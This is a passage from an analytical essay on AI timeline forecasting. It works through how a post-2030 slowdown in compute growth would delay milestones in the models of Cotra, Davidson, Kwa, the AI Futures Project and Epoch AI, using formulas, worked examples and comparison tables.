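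Work inside AI companies may also differ from the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capabilities. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take three years at the historical pace and almost twelve if compute growth of 1.4x a year slowed software progress in proportion.

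## How far a slowdown moves forecast dates

In the simplest case, effective compute grows by g1 orders of magnitude a year until a break and by g2 afterwards. If a milestone is still D orders of magnitude away at the break, reaching it takes D/g2 years instead of D/g1, so

delay = D × (1/g2 − 1/g1)

Forecast dates stay the same for milestones that AI reaches before the slowdown begins. The slowdown delays later milestones in proportion to the progress still needed when it begins, which is why Whitfill and colleagues project a delay of two years for one-week tasks and four years for one-month tasks.

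A forecaster who already has a date from the old trend doesn't need to know the distance. If the milestone would have taken T more years after the break, then D = g1 × T and

delay = T × (g1/g2 − 1)

If growth halves, progress that would have taken one year on the old trend takes two. A slowdown that starts one year earlier therefore delays every later milestone by one more year.

A temporary slowdown causes a limited delay. If growth falls from g1 to g2 for n years and then returns to g1, a milestone beyond the slow period arrives n × (1 − g2/g1) years late, however far away it is. Three years at half speed would therefore delay it by a year and a half. Nesov expects a crash in the early 2030s followed by faster growth. Forecast dates for distant milestones depend heavily on whether growth returns to its old rate.

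### An example with three orders of magnitude left

Suppose a milestone is three orders of magnitude of effective compute away at the start of 2030. This distance is made up to make the models easy to compare. Training compute has been growing 2.6x a year, as in Kwa's schedule, and software efficiency 3x. Together they add about 0.89 orders of magnitude a year (0.41 + 0.48). The table shows how many years it then takes to reach the milestone.

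| Growth of training compute from 2030 | Software keeps its pace | Software slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6x (no break) | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Kwa's schedule (2x, falling gradually) | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| 1.55x (Nesov and Dean) | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| 1.4x | 4.8 | 9.5 |
| none | 6.3 | never |

At 1.4x a year, compute adds only 0.15 orders of magnitude annually. If software keeps improving 3x a year, the combined gain falls to 0.62 orders of magnitude a year, and the smaller training runs delay the milestone by about a year and a half, from the first half of 2033 to late 2034. If software slows in proportion to compute, to 1.47x a year, the combined gain falls to 0.31, and the slower software delays the milestone by almost five more years, to mid-2039.

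The last column assumes that software progress slows immediately. If half of the remaining adjustment happens each year instead, software gains an extra 0.45 orders of magnitude during the transition, and the wait falls from 9.5 years to about 8.1.

Faster software progress shortens the delay. With software improving 10x a year before the slowdown, Ho's best guess for early 2026, a fall in compute growth to 1.4x a year would delay the same milestone by half a year if software kept its pace, or by 3.9 years if it slowed in proportion. An earlier slowdown lengthens the delay. With software at 3x a year again, moving the start of the slowdown from 2030 to 2028 adds 0.9 years to the delay if software keeps its pace, or 3.7 years if it slows in proportion.

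The growth paths differ much more over a decade. Between 2030 and 2040, training compute grows about 14,000-fold at 2.6x a year, 550-fold on Kwa's schedule and 29-fold at 1.4x a year. If the old trend continued, effective compute would rise by 8.9 orders of magnitude over that decade, and a milestone that requires this increase would arrive in 2040. With training compute growing 1.4x a year, the milestone would arrive in 2044 if software progress kept its pace and in 2058 if software progress slowed in proportion.

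### Why the probability peaks early and then has a long tail

When the amount of effective compute needed to reach a milestone is uncertain, the chance of reaching it in a given year is roughly the probability per order of magnitude of effective compute, multiplied by the number of orders of magnitude gained that year. A slowdown reduces only the number of orders of magnitude gained.

Suppose a milestone needs up to ten more orders of magnitude from the start of 2027, with every value in that range equally likely. Growth follows the same path as in the example above, slowing in 2030.

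| | No break | Compute at 1.4x, software keeps its pace | Compute at 1.4x, software slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per year until 2030 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| Chance per year from 2030 | 8.9% | 6.2% | 3.1% |
| 10th percentile | 2028 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Median | 2032 | 2033 | 2037 |
| 90th percentile | 2037 | 2040 | 2050 |

In the last column, the slowdown moves the median by about five years and the 90th percentile by 13, but does not change the 10th percentile.

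The break can also create a peak in the forecast that is unrelated to the most likely requirement. Suppose the distance follows a bell curve centred on five orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of three, excluding the small part that today's systems have already passed. If software slows in proportion to compute, the chance of arrival is about 8% in 2029 and a little over 3% in 2030. It then climbs to just over 4% around 2037, when effective compute reaches the centre of the curve. The most likely year is therefore 2029, although the median is about 2038. Cotra's 2022 forecast had a similar drop around 2040.

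Each year without the milestone also rules out some of the lower compute requirements, which makes the higher ones more likely. Epoch AI made a similar adjustment in its Direct Approach model because training runs of about 10^25 FLOP had not produced transformative AI. After a slowdown, the remaining requirements are the ones that effective compute will take longest to reach.

Davidson's model has a long tail of late AGI dates. In its *Monte Carlo analysis*, AGI arrives by 2029 in 10% of simulations, by 2032 in 20%, by 2043 in half and by about 2071 in 80%. The cumulative probability rises by an average of 3.2 percentage points a year between the first two dates but only 1.1 points a year between the last two. The slowdown only partly explains this drop, because Davidson also uses a very wide distribution of compute requirements, and in some simulations automation makes growth speed up again.

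Lifland's personal forecast from December 2025, which the AI Futures Project published with its model, is even more lopsided. His 10th percentile for an automated coder was mid-2027, his median was mid-2032 and his 90th percentile was 2085, while the model's 90th percentile was 2062. He set his dates later than the model's mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for data shortages, so slower compute growth explains only part of the 50-year gap between his median and 90th percentile. Kokotajlo's median was earlier, but he still gave a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

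### Published sensitivity tests

A sensitivity test changes one input, holding the others fixed, to measure how far the forecast date moves. Few published tests change compute growth alone.

| Model | Input changed | Result | Compute alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's projected compute in place of the past trend | 2 to 7 years later | Yes |
| AI 2027's coding forecast | Compute schedule, revised in May 2025 | 0 to 2 months later | Yes |
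| AI Futures Model | Slower series for compute and labour | About 1 year later | No |
| AI Futures Model | How the time horizon trend bends | Between 2028 and 2049 | No |
| Kwa's model | Diminishing returns (β) of 0.9 | 2034 instead of 2032 | No |
| Davidson's model | Median requirement of 10^31 FLOP, not 10^36 | 2034 instead of 2043 | No |

The two tests that change only compute growth produce very different delays, and the delay formula accounts for much of the difference. The AI 2027 forecast's median dates fell before its compute slowdown began, so little or no progress toward the milestones was left to slow. Whitfill and colleagues look at milestones that mostly come after the slowdown begins, and in their model software progress slows in proportion to compute. Their delays are therefore close to the longest a given slowdown can cause, unless returns to compute also decline.

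Whitfill and colleagues also released a web tool that converts any path of compute, in FLOP or in dollars, into a path for the time horizon. For dollar inputs, the tool assumes that computation per dollar keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate. Users who expect it to grow more slowly have to enter FLOP instead.

Hadshar's comparison of Cotra's inputs with those of the superforecasters is almost a third test, but the superforecasters expected spending to grow slowly from the start, so the comparison offers little evidence of how a slowdown beginning in 2030 would move forecast dates.

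### The bend in the time horizon trend

In the AI Futures Model, the revised compute series matters far less than the input that determines whether each doubling of the time horizon takes more or less effective compute than the last. If each doubling takes less, the trend curves upwards and eventually goes to infinity. Varying this input produces the range of forecast dates from 2028 to 2049. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the input's value.

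With Kokotajlo's inputs, the effect was smaller. The AI Futures Project reports that the forecast date for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034, when he assumed that every doubling was equally hard. When he also shortened the doubling time to about four months, the recent pace, the date was 2030. Kokotajlo was not sure he should keep his other inputs the same in these tests, because a different trend also changes what a given time horizon means.

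The compute schedule probably also accounts for part of the 21-year range. If the path to the automated coder is harder, more of the progress has to happen after 2030, when compute grows more slowly. In Kwa's approximation of the schedule, compute grows as much between 2030 and 2049 as it would in 11 years at 2.6x a year. If software slowed in step with compute, the slowdown would account for about eight of the 21 years. A test that changes only the bend can't separate the effect of the slowdown from that of the harder path.

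### Davidson's model and GATE

Davidson's estimates also combine several effects, but one of his simpler calculations lets us isolate the effect of a slowdown. In the summary published by Open Philanthropy, he estimates how long it would take to go from 20% to full automation without help from AI. Growth in effective compute falls from 0.7 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year over that period and averages about 0.5, so the required increase of four orders of magnitude takes eight years.

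With these numbers, fast growth lasts about 2.7 years, which leaves 2.1 orders of magnitude to cover at the slower rate. The delay is 2.1 × (1/0.4 − 1/0.7), or about 2.3 years.

Automation can offset a slowdown, but the slowdown also delays automation's contribution. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson estimates that AI adds more to the growth of software research than extra human researchers do once it has automated about 25% of cognitive tasks. He multiplies the automated share by the growth of effective compute, which he puts at roughly 100% a year, and compares the result with 25% growth in human research. If effective compute grew only 50% a year, AI would need to automate half of all cognitive tasks to contribute as much. Even with 100% growth, Davidson thinks the true threshold is somewhat higher than 25%, perhaps 35%, because the tasks not yet automated hold research back.

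Davidson's median is 2043, ten years earlier than the 2053 he gives for Cotra's model with the same distribution of compute requirements. The gap also includes the effects of automation and other changes to the model, so it does not measure the effect of compute growth alone.

According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's model gives a median of 2040 with his original settings, and medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when forecasters update it with newer data. Compute and software both grew faster than he had expected, so this result does not show how much compute contributed. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, written by the developers of the model's code, describes its own analysis of which inputs matter most as "superficial".

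GATE, which gives AGI in 2034 with its median inputs, calculates compute growth from the planner's investment rather than from a schedule the user can change. A user can slow compute growth only indirectly, for example by making rapid expansion more expensive or investors less certain, and those changes also affect consumption and economic growth. Because the search for the best plan can fail, Epoch AI recommends changing the inputs slightly to see whether a surprising result still appears.

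### Changing only compute in Kwa's model

Kwa published a sensitivity analysis of his own model. For each input, he plotted the median year in which AI can do 99% of AI research tasks, while drawing the other inputs from their usual ranges. Steeper diminishing returns to software research and slower automation delayed the date most, while the other inputs had modest effects.

Even slow automation and steep diminishing returns have to be fairly extreme to move the forecast date far. METR reports that slow automation pushes the median past 2036 only if raising the share of automated tasks from 50% to 73% takes more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency. Setting β, which measures diminishing returns, to 0.9, near the top of Kwa's range, gives 2034. Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 requires both slow automation and steep diminishing returns.

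The relative weight of labour and compute in research makes little difference, because both grow quickly in the model. Compute grows on a set schedule, and automation multiplies the labour available for the remaining tasks. The compute schedule itself may still matter. Kwa gives ranges for the other inputs but only one path each for compute and human labour, so his finding of "modest effects" does not cover slower compute growth.

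His two equations are simple enough to fill this gap. The table shows their solutions using the middle of each range and changing only how fast compute grows from 2030.

| Growth of compute from 2030 | AI can do 99% of research tasks |
|---|---|
| 2.6x a year | early 2032 |
| Kwa's schedule | mid-2032 |
| 1.4x a year | early 2034 |
| none | around 2045 |

Kwa's taper delays the forecast date by about half a year compared with uninterrupted growth, while a drop in growth to 1.4x delays it by two years. Raising β to 0.9 has about the same effect as the drop to 1.4x, so compute growth would be among the more important inputs if its range extended that low.

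These are single runs with mid-range inputs, not medians, although the run with Kwa's schedule comes close to his published median. In that run, AI can do about 95% of the tasks when compute growth slows, and 2.1 orders of magnitude are left. At 1.4x, the rest takes 4.1 years. It would take 2.7 years if software progress kept the pace it had when compute growth slowed, and 5.6 years if it slowed in proportion to compute growth. The model's estimate falls between the two because automation keeps adding research labour, while slower compute growth holds back experiments.

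## Whether slower growth should be the default assumption

In Kwa's model, changing the assumption about compute after 2030 moves the forecast date by half a year to 13 years, so the choice of default matters. Forecasters have defended four assumptions. Epoch AI extrapolates the recent trend to 2030 because it finds no convincing reason for an earlier break. Kwa and the AI Futures Project assume that growth slows gradually, because chips, money, energy and staff will all become harder to add but none runs out on a known date. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov assumes that spending stops rising once it reaches a ceiling, after which only better chips add computing power. In Davidson's model, AI takes over some chip design, so growth can speed up.

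These positions conflict less than they appear to, despite their different numbers, because they apply to different futures. Nesov's ceiling holds only if AI has not become a transformative commercial success, while Davidson's acceleration comes only after AI can do much of the research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), says AI progress could plausibly slow or plateau by 2030, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. A model with a fixed compute path can represent only one of these futures at a time.

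### How earlier assumptions compared with the 2020s

One way to choose a default is to check how earlier assumptions turned out. Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but the later figure was 10.7x. An increase that takes 20 years at 3.6x a year takes less than 11 at 10.7x.

The comparison comes from John Crox, who put newer Epoch AI data into Davidson's model in 2025. The table shows yearly growth for each input. Cotra's range for spending before 2025 is the growth needed to go from the $2–8 million she guessed unreleased runs cost in 2020 to the $1 billion she assumed for 2025. Davidson's figure combines growth in world output (3%), in the share of output spent on chips (19%) and in the share of those chips that the largest run uses (55%).

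| Input | Cotra | Davidson, before wake-up | Later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 2.6–3.5x until 2025, then 1.3–1.4x | 1.9x | 2.5x |
| Price-performance | 1.3x | 1.26x | 1.35–1.6x |
| Training length | no separate input | no separate input | 1.4x |
| Software efficiency | 1.2–1.4x | 1.2x | 3x |
| Effective compute | 4.2–6.5x until 2025, then 2.1–2.6x | 3x | 11–12x |

Crox puts Davidson's total at 2.5x instead of 3x, apparently because he treats hardware improvement in the model as very slow. Astral Codex Ten concludes, mostly correctly, that both forecasters came close on spending and chip prices but were far off on software. Software accounts for between two-thirds and three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale, depending on whose total one uses. Astral Codex Ten also lists training length as missing from both models, but it matters less than it seems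 to because Cotra projects the cost of a run, which already rises when the run occupies its chips for longer.

Cotra's software estimate was low partly because her main source, the AlexNet study, implied progress of 1.7x a year. Astral Codex Ten explains that the study measured progress on an easy task with little left to improve, and that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks. Even without Cotra's downward adjustment, her estimate would have been far below 3x a year.

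Astral Codex Ten also writes that Davidson's model predicts 2030 when given Epoch AI's numbers. In Crox's analysis, those numbers alone move full automation only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from his judgement that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowers the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The newer data also include projections of what companies plan to build, so the comparison is not purely with outcomes.

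The underestimates are weak evidence about growth after 2030. Most of the error concerns software, and a forecaster can be wrong about software but right about how much investors will spend. Where forecasts of spending growth were too low, correcting them also means that spending would reach any limit sooner. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Three more years of 4x annual growth would bring that to $2.6 trillion a year. Faster growth in the 2020s therefore makes both early milestones and an early slowdown more likely.

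Cotra expected growth in spending to fall sharply in 2025, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending has since grown 3x and 4x a year. Those totals cover much more than the largest training run, but they make it unlikely that a slowdown began in 2025. Superforecasters in 2022 expected even slower growth, and Hadshar notes that their figures were already inaccurate by 2023.

This is a reason to distrust predicted slowdowns that aren't based on a specific limit, and perhaps to assume that growth will slow somewhat later. The reason is modest because all of these forecasts missed the same investment boom. Crox still assumed that compute growth would fall from 4x to 2.5x a year by about 2030, reasoning that leading companies would otherwise each have to spend close to $1 trillion on data centres for training and running the next generation of models.

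### Epoch AI's case for extrapolating to 2030

Training compute has grown 4–5x a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, argues that forecasters should expect this to continue unless they can point to an obvious obstacle. Someone who extrapolated the trend in 2020 would have predicted the size of the largest training run of 2024 fairly well. If the trend holds until 2030, the largest run will use about 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times as much as the leading models at the time of the report. The hardware for it would cost about $200 billion and draw around 10 gigawatts.

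A shorter companion piece, Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, answers six arguments for a slowdown.

| Possible cause | Epoch AI's answer |
|---|---|
| Larger models stop improving | Benchmarks and revenue show no clear sign of it |
| Training text runs out | Public text lasts until at least 2027, and developers can generate synthetic data |
| Electricity runs short | Unlikely before 2028; afterwards solar power with batteries, off-grid gas and training across several sites can help |
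| Investors stop paying | If AI revenue stays on trend, it will match the required investment by 2030 |
| Better algorithms replace compute | Algorithms have been improving all along, and faster progress would probably encourage companies to use more compute |
| Running models takes up the chips | Training and running models get similar amounts of compute, and better training makes models more useful to run |

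The answers about data and electricity are fairly convincing for the late 2020s, because companies have already found ways around both problems. The answer about investors is weaker because it relies on extrapolating revenue, which will stay on trend only if AI keeps improving. Epoch AI itself calls investment the largest uncertainty.

A thousandfold increase in five years also requires faster growth than some estimates support. Epoch AI has training costs growing 2.5x a year and price-performance 1.3x, so training compute grows 3.25x a year, or about 360-fold over five years. The more recent rates of 3.5x and 1.49x make up the difference, but mainly through faster spending, which uses up the available money sooner.

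The report's case also stops at 2030, and its own trends would be hard to sustain for long after that. Epoch AI finds that the hardware cost of the largest AI clusters has grown 1.9x a year. At that pace, the cost would rise from $200 billion in 2030 to $5 trillion in 2035, nearly 5% of today's world output for one company's training system. Power for the largest training run has grown 2.1x a year, which would take it from 10 gigawatts in 2030 to about 400 in 2035. That is about 14% of the electricity that Epoch AI expects the world to use in 2030. An economy that AI had already transformed might manage this, but *AI in 2030* doesn't argue that an ordinary one could.

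Epoch AI has also published the opposite view. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Edelman and Ho expect a slowdown soon because cautious investors will expand step by step, and each larger expansion takes longer to build.

The two views differ more about the 2030s than about 2030 itself. Even if longer lead times delay every expansion, OpenAI would have roughly $160 billion worth of compute in early 2030, not far below the cost of Epoch AI's training cluster. *AI in 2030* finds that spending plans support the trend only until about 2028. Until then, extrapolation is the better default, and spending has so far exceeded Edelman and Ho's projections. Uninterrupted growth after 2030 would require such large sums and power stations that it should not be assumed without a separate argument.

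### Disappointing AI and falling investment

Assumptions about compute growth in the 2030s affect a forecast only in simulations where the milestone has not arrived by then. In those simulations, AI is also more likely to have disappointed the people paying for it, and slow progress tends to go with slow growth in spending. A forecaster who averages compute growth over all possible futures will therefore get a rate that is too high for those simulations.

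Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI sells well and compute keeps growing quickly, and a 40% chance that AI sells poorly and compute growth slows to 1.4x a year. Suppose also that the milestone arrives before 2030 in half of the futures where AI sells well and in a tenth of those where it sells poorly. There is then a 30% chance that AI sells well and the milestone hasn't arrived by 2030, and a 36% chance that AI sells poorly and it hasn't arrived. So if the milestone hasn't arrived by 2030, the chance of a slowdown rises from 40% to about 55%.

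*AI in 2030* describes what such a downturn might look like. If capabilities stalled, companies could cut back on training and concentrate on selling cheap access to models similar to those they already had. Growth in training compute would then slow more than growth in chip sales.

The strength of this effect depends on the milestone. AI could earn a trillion dollars a year without being able to do every job, so investors would have no reason to stop investing just because full automation had not arrived by 2030. They would probably be more worried if nobody had built an automated coder by then. In August, Halstead gave a 60% chance that one would exist by January 2030.

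Davidson's model captures part of the link between progress and spending. If AI can automate little, investors recognize its potential later and the economy grows more slowly, both of which hold back spending. But the model does not let investors spend less because they are disappointed. The version of GATE with an uncertain planner has a similar gap. Its planner invests more after learning that full automation is possible, but the model has no investors who lose patience.

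Cotra's model, Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model fix compute in advance, so a simulation with slow software progress and a high compute requirement gets as many chips as one in which AI is progressing well. The Direct Approach model draws the growth of investment at random, but Epoch AI extrapolates that growth separately from AI's results, so poor results don't reduce investment in this model either.

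A fixed schedule can still allow for this on average. The modeller has to estimate how fast compute would grow if the milestone had not arrived, as Lifland and Jurkovic did in 2025 when they halved compute growth from 2029. But a single schedule assumes the same compute growth whether AI is close to the milestone and earning large revenues or has stalled.

In his conservative scenario, Crox manually paired slower compute growth with slower software progress. Compute growth falls to 1.5x a year in the early 2030s, software also improves only 1.5x a year, and automating research takes more compute than in his central scenario. He compares this to an AI winter, a period when funding for AI falls sharply. The data centres that train the AI of 2035 cost only about $15 billion, and full automation arrives around 2036.

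### AI that speeds up chip production

Fixing compute in advance also ignores the possibility that AI may speed up its growth by designing chips, running the factories or building data centres. The AI Futures Project's forecasters correct for this themselves. In August, Lifland shortened the model's takeoffs, mainly to allow for the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. Halstead thought including these effects would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

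Halstead's correction puts a random limit on the length of the takeoff, the time between an automated coder and AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. There is a 25% chance each of a two-year limit, a five-year limit, a ten-year limit and no limit. This shortens a simulated 12-year takeoff to just over seven years on average and leaves an 18-month takeoff unchanged. The limit does not make the automated coder arrive any sooner, so slow compute growth before that point still has its full effect.

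Davidson's model already includes hardware automation, and by the final year before full automation, FLOP per dollar doubles every 0.3 years. *AI in 2030* cites a theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least a 50-fold improvement in AI chips. A 50-fold improvement would take 15 years at the historical rate of 1.3x a year, but less than two years at Davidson's final rate.

Crox's model allows one year between designing a chip and producing it. This seems reasonable for a chip that existing factories can make, but optimistic for anything that needs a new factory, which Edelman and Ho estimate takes four to five years to build. Faster growth in chip spending also has little effect late in the process. When Crox raised the growth rate after wake-up from 19% to 40% a year, takeoff in his central scenario came only about four months sooner, probably because AI was already close to full automation.

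Hardware automation is a good reason to doubt a schedule like Kwa's, in which compute growth keeps falling until 2058, in simulations where AI can do nearly all research. It is a weaker reason to reject a slowdown in the early 2030s, because AI has to be very capable before it can speed up factory construction, and the additional chips arrive years later. Automation also helps least in the slow-progress simulations that produce the latest dates, because AI in those simulations cannot yet do the work.

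### An averaged path or a mixture

A modeller who is unsure when growth in computing power will slow can average the possible paths and run the model on the result. Alternatively, the modeller can use a mixture, drawing one path for each simulation and combining the resulting dates.

Suppose effective compute grows by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year until a slowdown and by 0.3 a year afterwards. The slowdown is equally likely to come at the start of 2028, 2032 or 2036, and a milestone requires 4.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than is available at the start of 2028.

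| Path | Growth 2028–2031 | Growth 2032–2035 | Growth from 2036 | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break in 2028 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2043 |
| Break in 2032 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2035 |
| Break in 2036 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2033 |
| Average of the three | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2035 |

The averaged path gives a single date, 2035. The mixture has the same median, but also a one-in-three chance of 2033 and a one-in-three chance of 2043. The early break delays the date by eight years, while the late break brings it forward by only two, because the wait is the distance divided by the growth rate and becomes very long when growth is slow.

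The difference remains when the compute requirement is uncertain. If the distance to the milestone follows a bell curve centred on 4.5 orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of one, the averaged path gives a 4% chance of reaching the milestone before 2032 and a 7% chance of not having reached it by 2040. The mixture gives 12% and 29%. Simulations with a break in 2028 make up a third of the total, but 72% of those that have not reached the milestone by 2036.

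The two methods differ less when the range of possible requirements is very wide. If the remaining distance is equally likely to be anything from zero to ten orders of magnitude, the chance of arrival by a given year depends only on the average progress made by then, and both methods give the same answer until 2045. Using a single path therefore causes less error in Cotra's model, which has a very wide range, than in a model with a narrower estimate based on recent trends.

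Of the models with a preset compute path, the Direct Approach comes closest to using a mixture of paths, because it samples both the spending cap and the growth rate. Kwa and the AI Futures Project each use a single path. Nesov's growth rate of 1.55x a year is an average over a crash and a recovery. A good mixture would also make early slowdowns in compute growth more common in simulations where AI progresses slowly.

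*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, advises policymakers to use forecasts to build scenarios rather than plan around a single date. It also recommends that independent researchers systematically compare compute-based models with outcomes, since the field has few resolved forecasts. Modellers could help with both by publishing a separate date for each break year alongside the combined forecast. Planners could then see how much a slowdown would change the forecast date, and readers could discard each path once compute data had ruled it out.
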